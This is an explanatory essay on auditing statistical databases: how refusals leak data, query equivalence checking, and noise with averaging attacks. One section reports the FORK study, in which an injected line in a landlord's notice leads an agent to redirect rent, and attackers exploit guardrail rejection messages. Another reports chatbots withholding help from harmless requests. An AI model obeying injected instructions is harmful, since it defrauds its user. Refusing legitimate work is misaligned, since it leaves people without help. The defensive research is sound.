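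When each person's value is a zero or a one, an exact auditor has to consider which combinations of values fit the answers, and with N people there are 2ᴺ combinations. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000) found a fast method for counts over a single range, such as everyone aged 30 to 40. They proved the problem NP-hard for counts over two ranges at once, such as everyone aged 30 to 40 who joined between 2015 and 2020. This means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) extended this work to other statistics on data with a finite number of possible values. They identified every class of query that a computer can audit efficiently and showed that the rest are coNP-complete, which is hard in much the same sense, provided a conjecture about constraint problems holds. These results are about the worst case,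 and a small or orderly table may still be easy to audit.

Kleinberg and colleagues also offer an approximate auditor that is fast and safe but may refuse more queries than it needs to. As Shmatikov explains it, the auditor checks whether each patient with the disease has a counterpart without it who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping their diagnoses would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers cannot reveal which of the two has the disease. If any patient with the disease lacks a counterpart, the auditor refuses, even though the answers might still be harmless. This test uses the patients' actual diagnoses, so a refusal can itself reveal something about them, which is the subject of the next section.

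### How early queries limit later ones

Since the audit expert can store at most N − 1 independent rows, a table of N people allows at most N − 1 answers that add new information. After that, the system can answer only queries whose results the requester could already calculate. Later systems deliberately set a limit of this kind, called a privacy budget.

How many queries the auditor can answer depends on which one comes first. In the three-person example, if the auditor first gives the total of all three salaries, it must then refuse the total of any pair, because subtracting that from the full total would expose the third person's salary. If someone asks about a pair first, the auditor can answer that query and one more about another pair. In a department of 34, answering the department total rules out all 34 queries of the form "everyone except one person", while an auditor that never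 gave the total could answer 33 of them.

Chin and Ozsoyoglu proved that collecting queries and choosing the largest set that is safe to answer is an NP-complete problem, so with many queries there is no known way to be sure of finding that set in reasonable time. The largest set may also not be the most useful. Denning and Schlörer point out that counting withheld statistics ignores how much each one matters to a study, and almost everybody would rather have the department total than 33 unusual subtotals.

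An analyst can block later queries without meaning to. If the first query to the staff table is for the total salary of the men in computer science, the auditor answers it and must then refuse the total for the whole department for as long as the data stay the same. An administrator can avoid this by entering the queries for the most important statistics before opening the system to users. If the department total is among them, the auditor will refuse the men's total instead.

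*Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) found that auditing sum queries on a large database leads to few denials. If queries pick out large, haphazard groups from a million people, they can rarely be combined to isolate one person's value until the number of queries approaches a million. Real analysts may see more denials because they ask about related groups, such as a department and its men, and two such queries can be enough to cause a denial.

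*AuditLock* (2026) examines the practice of checking synthetic data, which are invented records that imitate real ones, against a sample of real records. In its simulation, an attacker sent queries that each returned a statistic over all 400 sample rows, weighted by random plus and minus signs. The attacker's average recovery was 64% with 40 queries and 84% with 200, though no run recovered everything. With 360 queries half the runs did, and with 400, one for each row, all of them did. An auditor that waits until a value is exactly determined would step in after most of the information had leaked.

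The designers also have to choose whether the system tracks past queries separately for each user or together for all users. If it tracks them separately, everyone starts with a full allowance, but two users, or one person with two accounts, can pool their answers. A single shared history makes pooling useless, but an analyst who joins in the third year may be refused ordinary questions because of what other users asked in the first.

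## What does a refusal give away?

When an auditor refuses a query because the answer would expose somebody, the requester learns that it would have. That fact, combined with earlier answers, can be enough to work out the data.

Shmatikov illustrates this with an example by Kobbi Nissim, one of the computer scientists who identified the problem. Three people each have a secret number. A requester asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses. The requester can reason as follows:

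- The largest number can't be less than 5, because then the three would add up to less than 15.
- If it were more than 5, the auditor would have answered. An answer of 9, for example, would leave open who had the 9 and how the other two shared the remaining 6.
- The largest number is therefore 5, so all three numbers are 5.

The refusal reveals as much as the answer would have.

The same can happen when every query asks for a maximum. Suppose the auditor has disclosed that the largest of five numbers is 10, then refuses to give the largest of the first four. If one of those four were 10, the auditor would have no reason to refuse, because the answer would be 10 and nobody could tell which of the four it was. The auditor refuses only if the answer is below 10, since that answer would show that the fifth number is 10. So the refusal reveals the fifth number.

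A requester can repeat this across a whole table by splitting the people into groups of four. For each group, they ask for the largest value among all four, then among the first three, then among the first two. If the auditor refuses, the requester learns that the person just left out has the largest value, which they already know. If all values differ and the order is random, this happens in half of the groups and exposes one person in eight. Kenthapadi reports in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that earlier work had overlooked the problem, and that an attacker could use some of the published auditors to compromise a large fraction of the people in a database.

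A refusal can also reveal data when combined with a later answer. In another of Nissim's examples, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would reveal one of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first and second numbers. Only a sum very close to 0 or 200 would reveal either number that precisely, so both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. The requester then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers and gets 50. The second number can't be 99 or more, so the first two lie between 0 and 1 and the third lies between 49 and 50. The auditor gave the 50 because it did not account for what the requester had learned from its refusal.

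### Counting what refusals reveal

A minimum group size leaks information in the same way, even without an auditor. Suppose the minimum is five, and the requester knows that exactly four people work in the company's post room and only one woman works in computer science. They ask for the average age of "everyone in the post room, and any woman in computer science who earns more than $100,000". The query covers five people if she earns that much and four if she doesn't, so the system answers only if she does. Blurring the average age would not help, because the requester learns about her salary from whether the system answers.

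Say the requester knows that her salary is a multiple of $100 between $50,000 and $152,300, which leaves 1,024 possibilities. Each query with a well-chosen threshold halves them, so ten queries identify the salary. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because nine yes-or-no responses can form only 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and some pattern would have to fit more than one salary. In information theory terms, a yes-or-no response carries at most one bit, and identifying one of 1,024 equally likely values takes ten bits.

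Many refusals carry much less than a bit, because a response that the requester expects reveals little. If the system refuses 99% of the time, each response carries about 0.08 bits on average, but the rare answer carries about 6.6 bits. A refusal that rare would carry as much. In Nissim's example, a single refusal could reveal three numbers because the requester would have thought it very unlikely beforehand that all three were equal.

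Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply this kind of calculation to attacks on language models. If the secret is one of K equally likely values, each reply carries I bits about it, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of being wrong, the attack needs at least

((1 − ε) × log₂K − 1) / I

replies. With 1,024 values, a 10% chance of error and 0.08 bits per reply, that comes to 100 replies. The formula also shows why reasons are riskier than bare refusals. If a system picks one of 16 standard explanations each time, a message can carry up to four bits, and three messages could be enough to single out one value in 1,024.

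### Denials that the requester could predict

A denial reveals nothing if the requester could have worked it out beforehand. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim made this a design rule in *Simulatable auditing* (2005) and developed it further in *Denials leak information* (2013). An auditor is simulatable if a program with no access to the data could reproduce its decisions from the earlier queries, their answers and the new query. The requester has all of these, so they could run the program themselves to predict a denial.

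A simulatable auditor can decide like this:

1. Consider every set of data that fits the answers given so far.
2. Work out how each of them would answer the new query.
3. If any of those answers would expose somebody, refuse, whatever the real answer is.

In Nissim's first example, the requester knows that the sum is 15, so the largest number could be 5. The auditor therefore refuses to give the largest number, even if the real data are 1, 5 and 9. The requester learns nothing from this refusal, because every set of numbers that adds up to 15 would have led to it. The system can also explain the refusal in full, because the requester could have calculated everything in the explanation.

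The audit expert from the previous section, which checks sums, already follows the rule because it uses only the list of people in each query set, never their salaries. But this is true only if queries select people by facts the requester knows, such as department. In the post-room query, whether the woman is in the query set depends on her salary, so even an auditor that uses only query sets would leak her salary.

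Kenthapadi and colleagues gave a simulatable method for maximum queries that prevents the requester from learning anyone's exact value. For sum queries, they used a stricter definition of a breach, which occurs if the answers greatly change the probability that a person's value lies in some small interval. Their auditor draws random datasets that fit the past answers and refuses if the new answer would cause a breach in too many of them. Nabar and colleagues later developed auditors for mixtures of maximum and minimum queries.

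This protection leads to extra refusals. In the example with five numbers, the simulatable auditor always refuses to give the largest of the first four, even though the answer would be harmless four times out of five if the numbers are in random order. The auditor can still give the largest of the first three, because an answer below 10 would leave two people who might have the 10.

With yes-or-no data, an auditor that ignores the actual values and protects every diagnosis exactly would have to refuse every count, because any count might turn out to equal the size of the group. Shmatikov concludes that an auditor for such data should consider the actual values, but then its refusals can leak information. If it refuses a count over two patients whenever the answer would be 0 or 2, either patient can infer from a refusal that the other has the same diagnosis. The probabilistic definition is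 one way to avoid both problems, because it allows small changes in what the requester believes.

Simulatability is also stricter than privacy requires. A refusal may depend on the data as long as what it reveals is harmless. In Nissim's first example, the auditor could be set in advance to refuse whenever the largest number is 10 or less and to answer otherwise. A refusal would then reveal only that nobody has more than 10, and an answer such as 12 would not show whose number it was. This auditor refuses less often than a simulatable one, but it has to keep track of what its refusals reveal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a general method for this, which derives everything that each denial leaks and adds it to the past answers when judging the next query. It covers sums, maximums, minimums and deviations. In the example with numbers from 0 to 100, an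 auditor of this kind would have refused the second sum as well.

### Refusing or lying

Researchers in logic and databases have studied the same problem for systems that answer questions about individual facts. They call the approach controlled query evaluation. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied refusal in 1983, and Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian studied lying in 1995.

Biskup and Weibert describe the parts of such a system in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*. An administrator lists the potential secrets, such as "this job applicant has cancer". The system keeps a log of what the user already knows and what it has told them. Before each answer, a component called the censor checks whether the answer and the log together would imply a secret. Whatever the user asks, it must seem possible to them that the applicant doesn't have cancer. The system is allowed to reveal that a healthy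 applicant is healthy.

Biskup and Weibert assume that the user knows the list of secrets and how the censor works. If the user asks whether an applicant has cancer, a censor that refused only harmful answers would answer "no" for a healthy applicant and refuse for a sick one, so a refusal would reveal the cancer. The censor must therefore refuse in both cases. It refuses whenever either possible answer would imply a secret, so its decision doesn't depend on the true answer, as in simulatable auditing.

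A database may also lack the information. Replying "I don't know" is not always safe, because a user may be able to deduce a secret from the fact that the database lacks some other piece of information. Refusing whenever the database has the answer is not always safe either, because the refusal then shows that the information exists. Besides refusing when the answer itself would reveal a secret, Biskup and Weibert's censor refuses under three other conditions, and they prove that all three are necessary.

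Lying avoids some of this, because the user doesn't see that the system has withheld anything. But a system that can only lie may have to lie earlier than another system would have to refuse. Suppose the secrets are that the applicant has AIDS and that the applicant has cancer, and the applicant has only cancer. The user asks, "Does the applicant have AIDS or cancer?" A truthful "yes" reveals neither secret by itself. The user then asks, "Does the applicant have AIDS?" If the system says "no", the user concludes that the applicant has cancer. If it says "yes", the user believes that the applicant has AIDS, which is also a secret. A system that can only lie therefore has to lie in reply to the first question, protecting "AIDS or cancer" as well as each disease. A system that can refuse can answer the first question truthfully and refuse the second.

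Biskup and Weibert prefer refusal where users act on the answers, as in a hospital, where doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication. However, the user notices the refusal, and the system withholds more answers than it would need to if it only had to protect the secrets themselves. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) sets out censors for lying, refusing and a combination of both. *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) looks at how to get more answers out of such systems when the data come with an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a subject.

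Rewording a question doesn't get past these censors, because two questions with the same logical meaning have the same consequences and the censor treats them alike. For this to work, the computer must be able to decide whether one statement implies another. Biskup and Weibert point out that this isn't always possible in first-order logic, the standard logic for statements about objects and their properties, unless the system restricts what the database and queries may contain.

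### When an attacker reads the refusal message

Guardrails for AI agents don't follow rules that a requester could calculate, so their refusal messages can reveal a good deal. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied how much these messages help an attacker. They consider a language model that uses tools on someone's behalf, with a guardrail that checks each action before it happens. If the guardrail rejects an action, it adds a message to the agent's session record, which an attacker may be able to read.

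In their example, a tenant asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by €100, but an attacker has added a line telling the agent to send the money to a different account. The agent tries to change both the amount and the account, and the guardrail rejects the change. Man and colleagues compare three messages it could give:

- "This request can't be completed as-is." The attacker learns only that the guardrail rejected the change, but the agent gives up and the rent stays wrong.
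- An explanation that the new account appears only in the notice, and that a recipient must appear in at least two transaction records. The agent looks for a second record, and the attacker forges one.
- A statement that the last payment was €1,100 to the old account, and that the tenant's request covers changing the amount but not the recipient. The agent corrects the payment, and the attacker gets no condition that a forged record could meet.

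FORK is their method for teaching a guardrail to write messages of the last kind. The guardrail is an ordinary language model whose weights stay fixed, and the method changes its list of written instructions, some about what to reject and others about what to say afterwards. Man and colleagues wrote 65 pairs of tasks, each with a legitimate goal and a harmful one in the same simulated environment. Over four rounds for each side, Claude Sonnet 5 both played the attacker and revised the guardrail's instructions according to what had worked. As the attacker, it tried to achieve the harmful goals, reading every rejection message and changing its tactics. A program checked the environment to see whether, for example, a payment had actually gone through.

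Man and colleagues then tested several versions on 474 scenarios that they had not used in training. In each scenario, an attacker read the guardrail's messages and altered the text that the agent saw. The attacker had five attempts and succeeded if any worked. The agent ran on the model Qwen3-Next-80B and the guardrail on the smaller Qwen3-32B.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Legitimate tasks completed with no attacker |
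|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanations following written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Explanations after training | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

The written rules told the guardrail to name a problem that others could check, not to reveal how it had detected the problem, and not to suggest any fix that an attacker could satisfy just by claiming something. These rules were sensible, but about 43 more attacks succeeded in 474 scenarios with the explanations than with the fixed message, and the explanations hardly helped legitimate tasks. After training, attacks succeeded about as often as with the fixed message, and legitimate tasks succeeded 9.8 percentage points more often.

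Two comparisons suggest that the attacker succeeded more often because it could read the messages. On AgentDojo, an older test with fixed attacks that ignore the messages, explanations raised the attack success rate only from 1.2% to 2.7%. When Man and colleagues trained the guardrail against an attacker that could not see the messages, 39.5% of attacks succeeded, about the same as with no training.

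The training changed the guardrail's decisions as well as its messages, so the table can't show how much the messages contributed. Man and colleagues separated the two effects in another test, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail. With the trained decisions and a fixed message, 22.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 60.1% of legitimate tasks under attack. With the trained messages added, 22.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 86.1% of those tasks.

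The table doesn't cover people who reword their own refused requests. In its scenarios, the attacker interferes with somebody else's session, and the guardrail has a protected copy of what the real user asked for. When someone rewords their own refused request, there is no honest request to compare with. Man and colleagues also ran 203 scenarios of that kind, in which FORK cut attack success from 54.9–76.6%, depending on the agent, to 14.7–34.6%, but they didn't compare fixed messages with explanations in those scenarios.

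Each version of the guardrail also comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The attacker in the test adapted during each attempt, but Man and colleagues warn that an attacker trained at length against the finished guardrail might find other weaknesses. They did not test malicious tools, and they say the messages may still be exploitable in other settings.

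### What an unexplained refusal costs honest users

In the same experiment, with the trained decisions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, replacing the informative messages with a fixed one lost about a quarter of all the legitimate tasks. Among attempts in which the guardrail rejected at least one action, the agent finished the user's task 79.2% of the time with informative messages and 58.1% with the fixed one. The agent also retried more with the fixed message, which gave no reason for the rejection, so the guardrail made 36.0 checks per completed task instead of 26.4.

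People who ask a chatbot again after an unhelpful reply face a similar difficulty. Zheng and colleagues' simulated conversations, described earlier, began with 398 harmless requests that sounded harmful. When the first message stated the user's innocent purpose, the models supplied between 25.1% and 72.1% of the information the user needed, roughly two to three times as much as when it didn't. So the models had been withholding information because they misread the user.

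Explaining the purpose of a request worked better than rephrasing it, so how well users did after an unhelpful reply depended on whether they guessed what was missing. The gap was widest with GPT-OSS-120B, the model that withheld the most at first. It eventually gave 52.5% of the information to users who explained and 15.3% to those who didn't. Conversations in both groups ranged from 4 to 12 turns, so extra turns alone don't explain the gap. Zheng and colleagues did not vary the wording of the refusals, so the study can't show how many more users would have explained their purpose if the model had asked.

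Zheng and colleagues found that models which began with a flat refusal had no lasting safety advantage once the user had explained. They rated each conversation by its most harmful reply, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 or more counts as harmful. GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 1.4 to 2.7, while that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was more forthcoming at first, rose from 1.5 to 2.1.

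## Can a computer tell whether two queries ask the same thing?

A system could record the queries it refuses and reject any new query that matches one. This would not stop a requester who combines permitted answers, as in the differencing attack. But it could stop simple rewording if the computer had a reliable test for whether two queries are the same. Whether such a test exists depends on what "the same" means.

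### Four meanings of "the same request"

Suppose the system has refused this query for the total salary of the women in computer science:

```sql
SELECT sum(salary) FROM staff WHERE dept = 'CS' AND gender = 'F'
```

The narrowest test compares the text and treats two queries as the same only if every character matches. Swapping the two conditions defeats it:

```sql
SELECT sum(salary) FROM staff WHERE gender = 'F' AND dept = 'CS'
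```

Comparing normal forms catches this. A normal form is one standard way of writing a request, and the system reduces different wordings to it before comparing them. If the standard puts conditions in alphabetical order, both queries reduce to the same text. But sorting doesn't help with this version:

```sql
SELECT sum(salary) FROM staff
WHERE gender = 'F' AND dept IN (SELECT dept FROM staff WHERE dept = 'CS')
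```

The inner query can only return computer science, so the whole query covers the same women as before. An equivalence test would detect this. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database.

The widest test compares what the requester would learn. Suppose they already have the men's total, $2,970,000, and now send this:

```sql
SELECT sum(salary) FROM staff WHERE dept = 'CS'
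```

This query is not equivalent to the refused one, because it returns $3,051,500 instead of $81,500. But the requester has already seen the men's total and can subtract it to get the refused number, which a colleague who has never seen that total cannot do. Whether the query is a reworded repeat therefore depends on who sends it, and a program cannot determine this by comparing only the two texts.

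### Files and web addresses with several spellings

Normal forms matter most where a system grants access by name. Suppose a company's web server must not give outsiders anything in its payroll folder. These addresses can all lead to the same file:

- `/payroll/salaries.csv`
- `/public/../payroll/salaries.csv`, where two dots mean "go up one folder"
- `/./payroll/salaries.csv`, where one dot means "stay in this folder"
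- `/%70ayroll/salaries.csv`, where `%70` is a code for the letter p

A server that refuses addresses beginning with `/payroll` will stop only the first address in the list. The usual rule is to reduce the address to its normal form, check permission on that form, and open exactly what passed the check.

The order of decoding and checking matters. If one program checks the address and another decodes it again afterwards, `%2570` gets through. `%25` stands for the percent sign, so the first decoding turns `%2570` into `%70`, and the second turns that into p.

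Text rules also can't deal with links. A folder called `/public/latest` may be a link to the payroll folder, and only the operating system can resolve it. The safest design checks the permissions attached to the file itself instead of comparing names, which is why rewording did not help Cox in the textbook example at the start. But a copy of the salaries saved in the archive folder is a different file with its own permissions. No normal form for addresses will connect the two files, although they contain the same information.

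### Normal forms for queries

Reducing a query to a normal form is easy if it selects records from one table and joins its conditions only with AND. The system sorts the conditions, drops duplicates and merges ranges, so that "age > 30 AND age > 40" becomes "age > 40". If conditions contradict each other, as in "dept = 'CS' AND dept = 'Maths'", the query selects no records.

Adding OR and NOT makes this much harder. Listing every combination of values that the conditions accept always gives a normal form, but 20 yes-or-no columns have more than a million possible combinations. Denning and Schlörer wanted equivalent queries to get the same blurred answer (the next section explains why), but concluded that nobody could efficiently reduce arbitrary conditions to a normal form. They suggested allowing only AND.

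That makes rewordings easy to recognise, but it does not protect the woman's salary, because the queries for the department total and the men's total use only AND. A requester can also replace a forbidden OR by adding up separate groups. For example, the total for "men, or women in computer science" is the men's total plus the total for women in computer science. Denning and Schlörer call the result paradoxical, because a database with the restricted language can release more detailed and accurate figures, which may give users more information.

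### Why no program can always decide equivalence

The full SQL language can express any statement of first-order logic about the tables, such as "every employee has a manager who earns more". In 1950 the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide, for every such statement, whether some finite database makes it true. The same limit applies to query equivalence:

1. Take any such statement and write a query that returns one row if it is true and nothing if it is false.
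2. Write another query that always returns nothing.
3. These two queries are equivalent exactly when no database makes the statement true.

A program that could decide every case of equivalence would therefore also decide Trakhtenbrot's problem, which is impossible.

*Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that no checker can always tell whether two queries are equivalent. Some checkers never call two different queries equivalent but fail to prove some equivalences that hold, while others never call two equivalent queries different but may overlook a difference.

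Showing that two queries differ is easier than showing that they are equivalent. As *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) points out, it takes just one database on which their results disagree. A program can try larger and larger databases, and if the queries differ, it will eventually find one. If they are equivalent, it will search forever, so in practice checkers stop at a fixed database size.

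A checker that tries only small tables can wrongly report that two queries are equivalent. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) gives the example of one query that lists only groups with at least three members and another that returns nothing. A checker that tries tables of up to two rows reports that they are equivalent, and it finds the difference only when it tries three. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) reports that in one published test suite, a fifth of the pairs that a checker had listed as "checked" were not equivalent. Two of those pairs differed only on databases with more than a thousand rows.

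### Matching simple queries piece by piece

Equivalence is decidable for queries that only select rows and join tables, with every condition an equality and all of them joined by AND. Chandra and Merlin showed in 1977 that two such queries, if they ignore duplicate rows, are equivalent exactly when each one maps onto the other. Here are two ways of listing the departments that employ a woman:

```sql
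A: SELECT DISTINCT x.dept FROM staff x WHERE x.gender = 'F'
B: SELECT DISTINCT x.dept FROM staff x, staff y
   WHERE x.gender = 'F' AND y.dept = x.dept
```

Query B also requires a colleague y in the same department, but y can be the same person as x. A containment mapping formalizes this by replacing each row name in one query with a row name from the other. The mapping must keep the output the same and turn every condition into one that the other query already guarantees.

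- **From B to A:** replace both x and y with x. The conditions become "x.gender = 'F'", which A contains, and "x.dept = x.dept", which always holds if no department is blank. So B returns every department that A returns.
- **From A to B:** replace x with x. A's only condition also appears in B, so A returns every department that B returns.

The queries are therefore equivalent. Now suppose B also requires "y.gender = 'M'". Replacing y with x would require x to be a man, but A requires x to be a woman, so no mapping exists. The failed mapping also gives a database on which the queries differ. If the table contains just one woman, A returns her department and the changed B returns nothing.

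Checking a proposed mapping is quick, but finding one may take a long time. If each query refers to the staff table ten times, there are 10¹⁰ ways to match the row names. Chandra and Merlin proved that deciding whether a mapping exists is NP-complete. But people rarely write queries with that many references to one table, so computing time is a smaller obstacle here than undecidability is for SQL as a whole.

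Counts and sums depend on duplicates, which these mappings ignore. In an example from *Few Rows Tell Them Apart*, one query returns each VIP customer's name once, and another returns it once for every VIP customer who has it, so their results differ only when two VIP customers share a name. The paper proves that if two select-and-join queries of this mixed kind differ, they differ on some database with at most 2ʷ × |Q| rows. Here |Q| is the number of table references in the larger query, and w is the largest number of columns in any one reference whose different values add extra copies to the result. For one pair of queries that join three tables, merging the columns that neither query uses lowers this limit from 192 rows to 24. A checker that finds no difference on any database up to the limit has proved the queries equivalent.

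### How far the provers get

In *Logos*, Ke, Li and Li (2026) have a language model produce either a proof that two queries are equivalent or a database on which they differ. A separate program, Rocq, checks every step, so a mistake by the model cannot produce a wrong verdict. SeQLean first tries automatic methods in a similar program, Lean, and uses a language model if they fail.

Narasayya and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*, use the query optimizer that databases already have. Microsoft SQL Server's optimizer contains rules for turning a query into other forms with the same meaning, so that it can pick the fastest. Their check applies these rules to both queries and looks for a form they share. If it finds one, the queries are equivalent, and otherwise the result is "unknown". The median check takes about 1.2 seconds.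 Lee, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Verified LLM-Based Query Rewriting for Microsoft SQL Server*, have built the method into a tuning tool.

| Checker | Pairs of queries tested | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Logos | 389, from optimizer tests, standard benchmarks and real applications | 86.9% |
| SQLSolver, the best earlier tool in that comparison | The same 389 | 64.0% |
| SeQLean | 397, from the rules of one optimizer | 28% |
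| SeQLean | 64, from research papers | 66% |
| SQL Server's optimizer rules | Language models' rewrites of real and benchmark queries | 37% |

Only the two tools tested on the same 389 pairs can be ranked from the table, because the other test sets differ. SeQLean's low figures mainly reflect unsupported SQL and timeouts rather than hard mathematics. Of the 397 pairs, 136 contained SQL that it doesn't support, and it ran out of time on 128. It finished its search and found nothing on only 21. The language model added three proofs and seven counterexamples across both sets.

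Finding differences between queries works better. Ding and colleagues' checker could process all 997 query pairs in a set derived from Spider, a benchmark for translating English into SQL. Of those pairs, 271 were not equivalent, and the best earlier tool of this kind could process only 162 of them.

Language models are less reliable when nothing checks their work. When Narasayya and Chaudhuri had them rewrite queries to run faster, about 32% of the new versions gave different results from the originals on the same database. The existing provers could not confirm any of the rewrites on TPC-DS, a benchmark of complicated business queries. To test whether two queries are equivalent, *SQLGovernor* (2025) has a language model describe where each output column comes from in both, then compares the descriptions column by column. This gives a judgement that may be useful, but not a proof.

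All of these test pairs come from people who wanted a faster or correct query. A requester trying to get round a refusal can choose a wording that the prover can't handle. They could, for instance, group the refused query by department and require the average of the squared salaries to be at least the square of the average salary. This never removes a group, because the difference between the two is the variance, which can't be negative. Gadgil and colleagues tried a condition of this kind on three tools. SeQLean immediately proved that the condition changes nothing, the prover QED could not prove it, and the checker VeriEQL confirmed it only for tables of up to three rows. On a related inequality, SeQLean also got stuck until a person supplied one more fact.

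An access control built on a prover would need a policy for queries on which the prover returns "unknown". Refusing them would turn away honest analysts whose queries are complicated, while answering them would let anyone repeat a denied request by wording it in a way the prover can't resolve.

### From the same result to the same knowledge

Two queries are strictly equivalent only if they return the same result on every possible database, including absurd ones. Adding "age < 1000" to a query changes the result on a table with a 1,200-year-old employee, so the two queries are not strictly equivalent. SeQLean lets a user rule out such tables by stating facts about the data, and then checks equivalence only for databases that fit those facts. Gadgil and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of queries that are equivalent only under some stated fact. Six of the pairs relied on facts that other checkers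 cannot express, for example that the total on every order line equals quantity times price.

In the broadest sense, a new query repeats a refused one if its answer determines the refused answer on every database consistent with what the requester already knows. In the running example, if the table records everyone as a man or a woman, the men's total and the department total together determine the women's total. The audit expert uses algebra to run this test for sums. No program can run it for every SQL query, for the same reason that none can always decide whether two queries are equivalent. Someone also has to tell the system what the requester knows, including anything they heard from colleagues.

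Instead of testing equivalence, a system could run both queries on the actual table and compare the records they select. This would connect "women in computer science" with "joined in 2019 with a doctorate in linguistics" if both select the same person, which no equivalence test would do. But if the system refuses the linguistics query for that reason alone, the requester can infer that the woman and the linguist are the same person.

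An equivalence test can also match queries that reveal different information. SeQLean treats a result as a set of rows and ignores their order. It would therefore classify "list all staff" and "list all staff, highest paid first" as equivalent, although the second ranks everyone by salary. Gadgil and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that their model also omits error messages and response times.

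### A legal test for repeated requests

Under section 14(2) of Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public authority that has "previously complied" with a request need not comply with an "identical or substantially similar" one from the same person until a reasonable interval has passed.

The ICO's guidance defines both terms by scope, meaning the criteria that fix what information the person wants. Requests are identical if the wording and the scope both match precisely. They are substantially similar if the scope is the same in different words, or if it does not differ significantly. The guidance gives examples:

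- A resident asks which factors influenced the council's decision to outsource street cleaning, and later asks why it decided to outsource it. The scope is the same.
- A requester asks a school how many pupils it disciplined between September 2017 and July 2018, and later asks about the academic year 2017–2018. The academic year includes August, but pupils were on holiday then, so the requests are substantially similar.
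- Someone asks for a parish council's minutes from October 2010 to September 2011, and later for July 2010 to May 2012. The later request covers 11 more months, so the council must treat it as new.

The two school requests are not equivalent in the database sense, because the answers would differ if the school had disciplined anyone in August. The school can treat them as the same because it knows what its records are likely to contain. This is close to comparing the results of two queries on one actual database and allowing small differences. The ICO expects authorities to be able to explain why they consider a difference insignificant.

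The ICO's rule also applies to parts of a request. If someone asks for three policies and has already received two of them, the authority may decline those two but must deal with the third. According to the regulator's shorter guide, *Vexatious and repeated requests*, a shared subject is not enough to make a request a repeat.

The rule does not cover requests that the authority refused. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Non-compliant FOI compliance?* (2015) describes a case in which the Department for Work and Pensions refused to name charities and companies that gave placements to people on its work schemes, then called an almost identical request a repeat. The ICO ruled that the department could not treat the second request as a repeat because it had not complied with the first.

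By contrast, in the earlier *Wakefield Metropolitan District Council (Decision Notice)* of 2013, the ICO let the council treat a request about payments to departing employees as a repeat, although the council had refused or partly refused the previous requests. This is hard to reconcile with the words "previously complied" or with the current guidance.

Section 14(2) can use a loose test because it normally protects officials' time rather than a secret. If an authority wrongly treats two requests as the same, the person usually already has most of the information. When someone repeats a recently refused request and is clearly unhappy with the first decision, the guidance suggests that, instead of refusing again, the authority should ask whether they want that decision reviewed.

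## What goes wrong when added noise depends on recognising repeats?

Some databases add a small random error, called noise, to their answers to statistical queries. If the staff database added noise to every total, subtracting the men's total from the department's would no longer give the exact salary of the only woman in computer science. But a requester who gets the same statistic many times, with a different error each time, can average out the errors. The usual remedy is to give a repeated query the same error every time, so the protection depends on recognising repeats.

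### Averaging away the noise

Suppose the database adjusts each count by a random number drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. About two-thirds of the answers will be within 2 of the true count. The requester can't tell from one answer whether the department has 33 people or 34. If the requester asks n times and the errors are independent, the average of the answers has a standard deviation of 2/√n.

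| Answers averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that rounding the average gives the exact count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 68% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 95% |

This is an averaging attack. More noise only delays it, because doubling the noise means the requester needs four times as many answers. Totals need far more noise than counts, since the noise has to hide one person's whole salary. If the noise on the department's salary total had a standard deviation of $240,000, averaging 2,304 answers would reduce it to $5,000.

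The remedy is sticky noise, which the system computes from the query or its query set so that asking again returns the same number. Denning's *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980) proposed an early version that leaves out records instead of adding a number. Every record has a random-looking string of bits. The system turns the query's description into a pattern of one to four bits and skips the records whose bits match it, leaving out between one in 16 and half of all records. The same description always produces the same pattern, so repeating it word for word gains nothing.

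Describing the same people differently produces a different pattern, and so a new sample. A requester interested in men aged 50 or over could ask about people who are not women and not under 50. They could also ask about "men aged 50 or over, or pregnant men", which adds nobody. Denning calculated how many rewordings a requester would need to estimate a count to within one record, with 95% confidence. For a group of 100 people, the requester would need over 1,500 queries if the system leaves out half of the records, and 100 if it leaves out one in 16. She thought this would stop someone working by hand, but warned that a computer might generate the queries systematically.

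Denning therefore wanted the system to reduce each description to a normal form before computing the pattern, but this is impractical for arbitrary conditions, as explained in the previous section. Three years later, Denning and Schlörer considered computing the noise from the query set instead, which makes the wording irrelevant, but they rated this as less effective.

### Why Diffix uses several layers of noise

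Diffix, the source of the staff table, addressed the problem in 2017. It generates noise with a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting value, called a seed, into a random-looking number. The same seed always gives the same number, so Diffix includes a secret value in each seed to prevent an analyst from calculating the noise.

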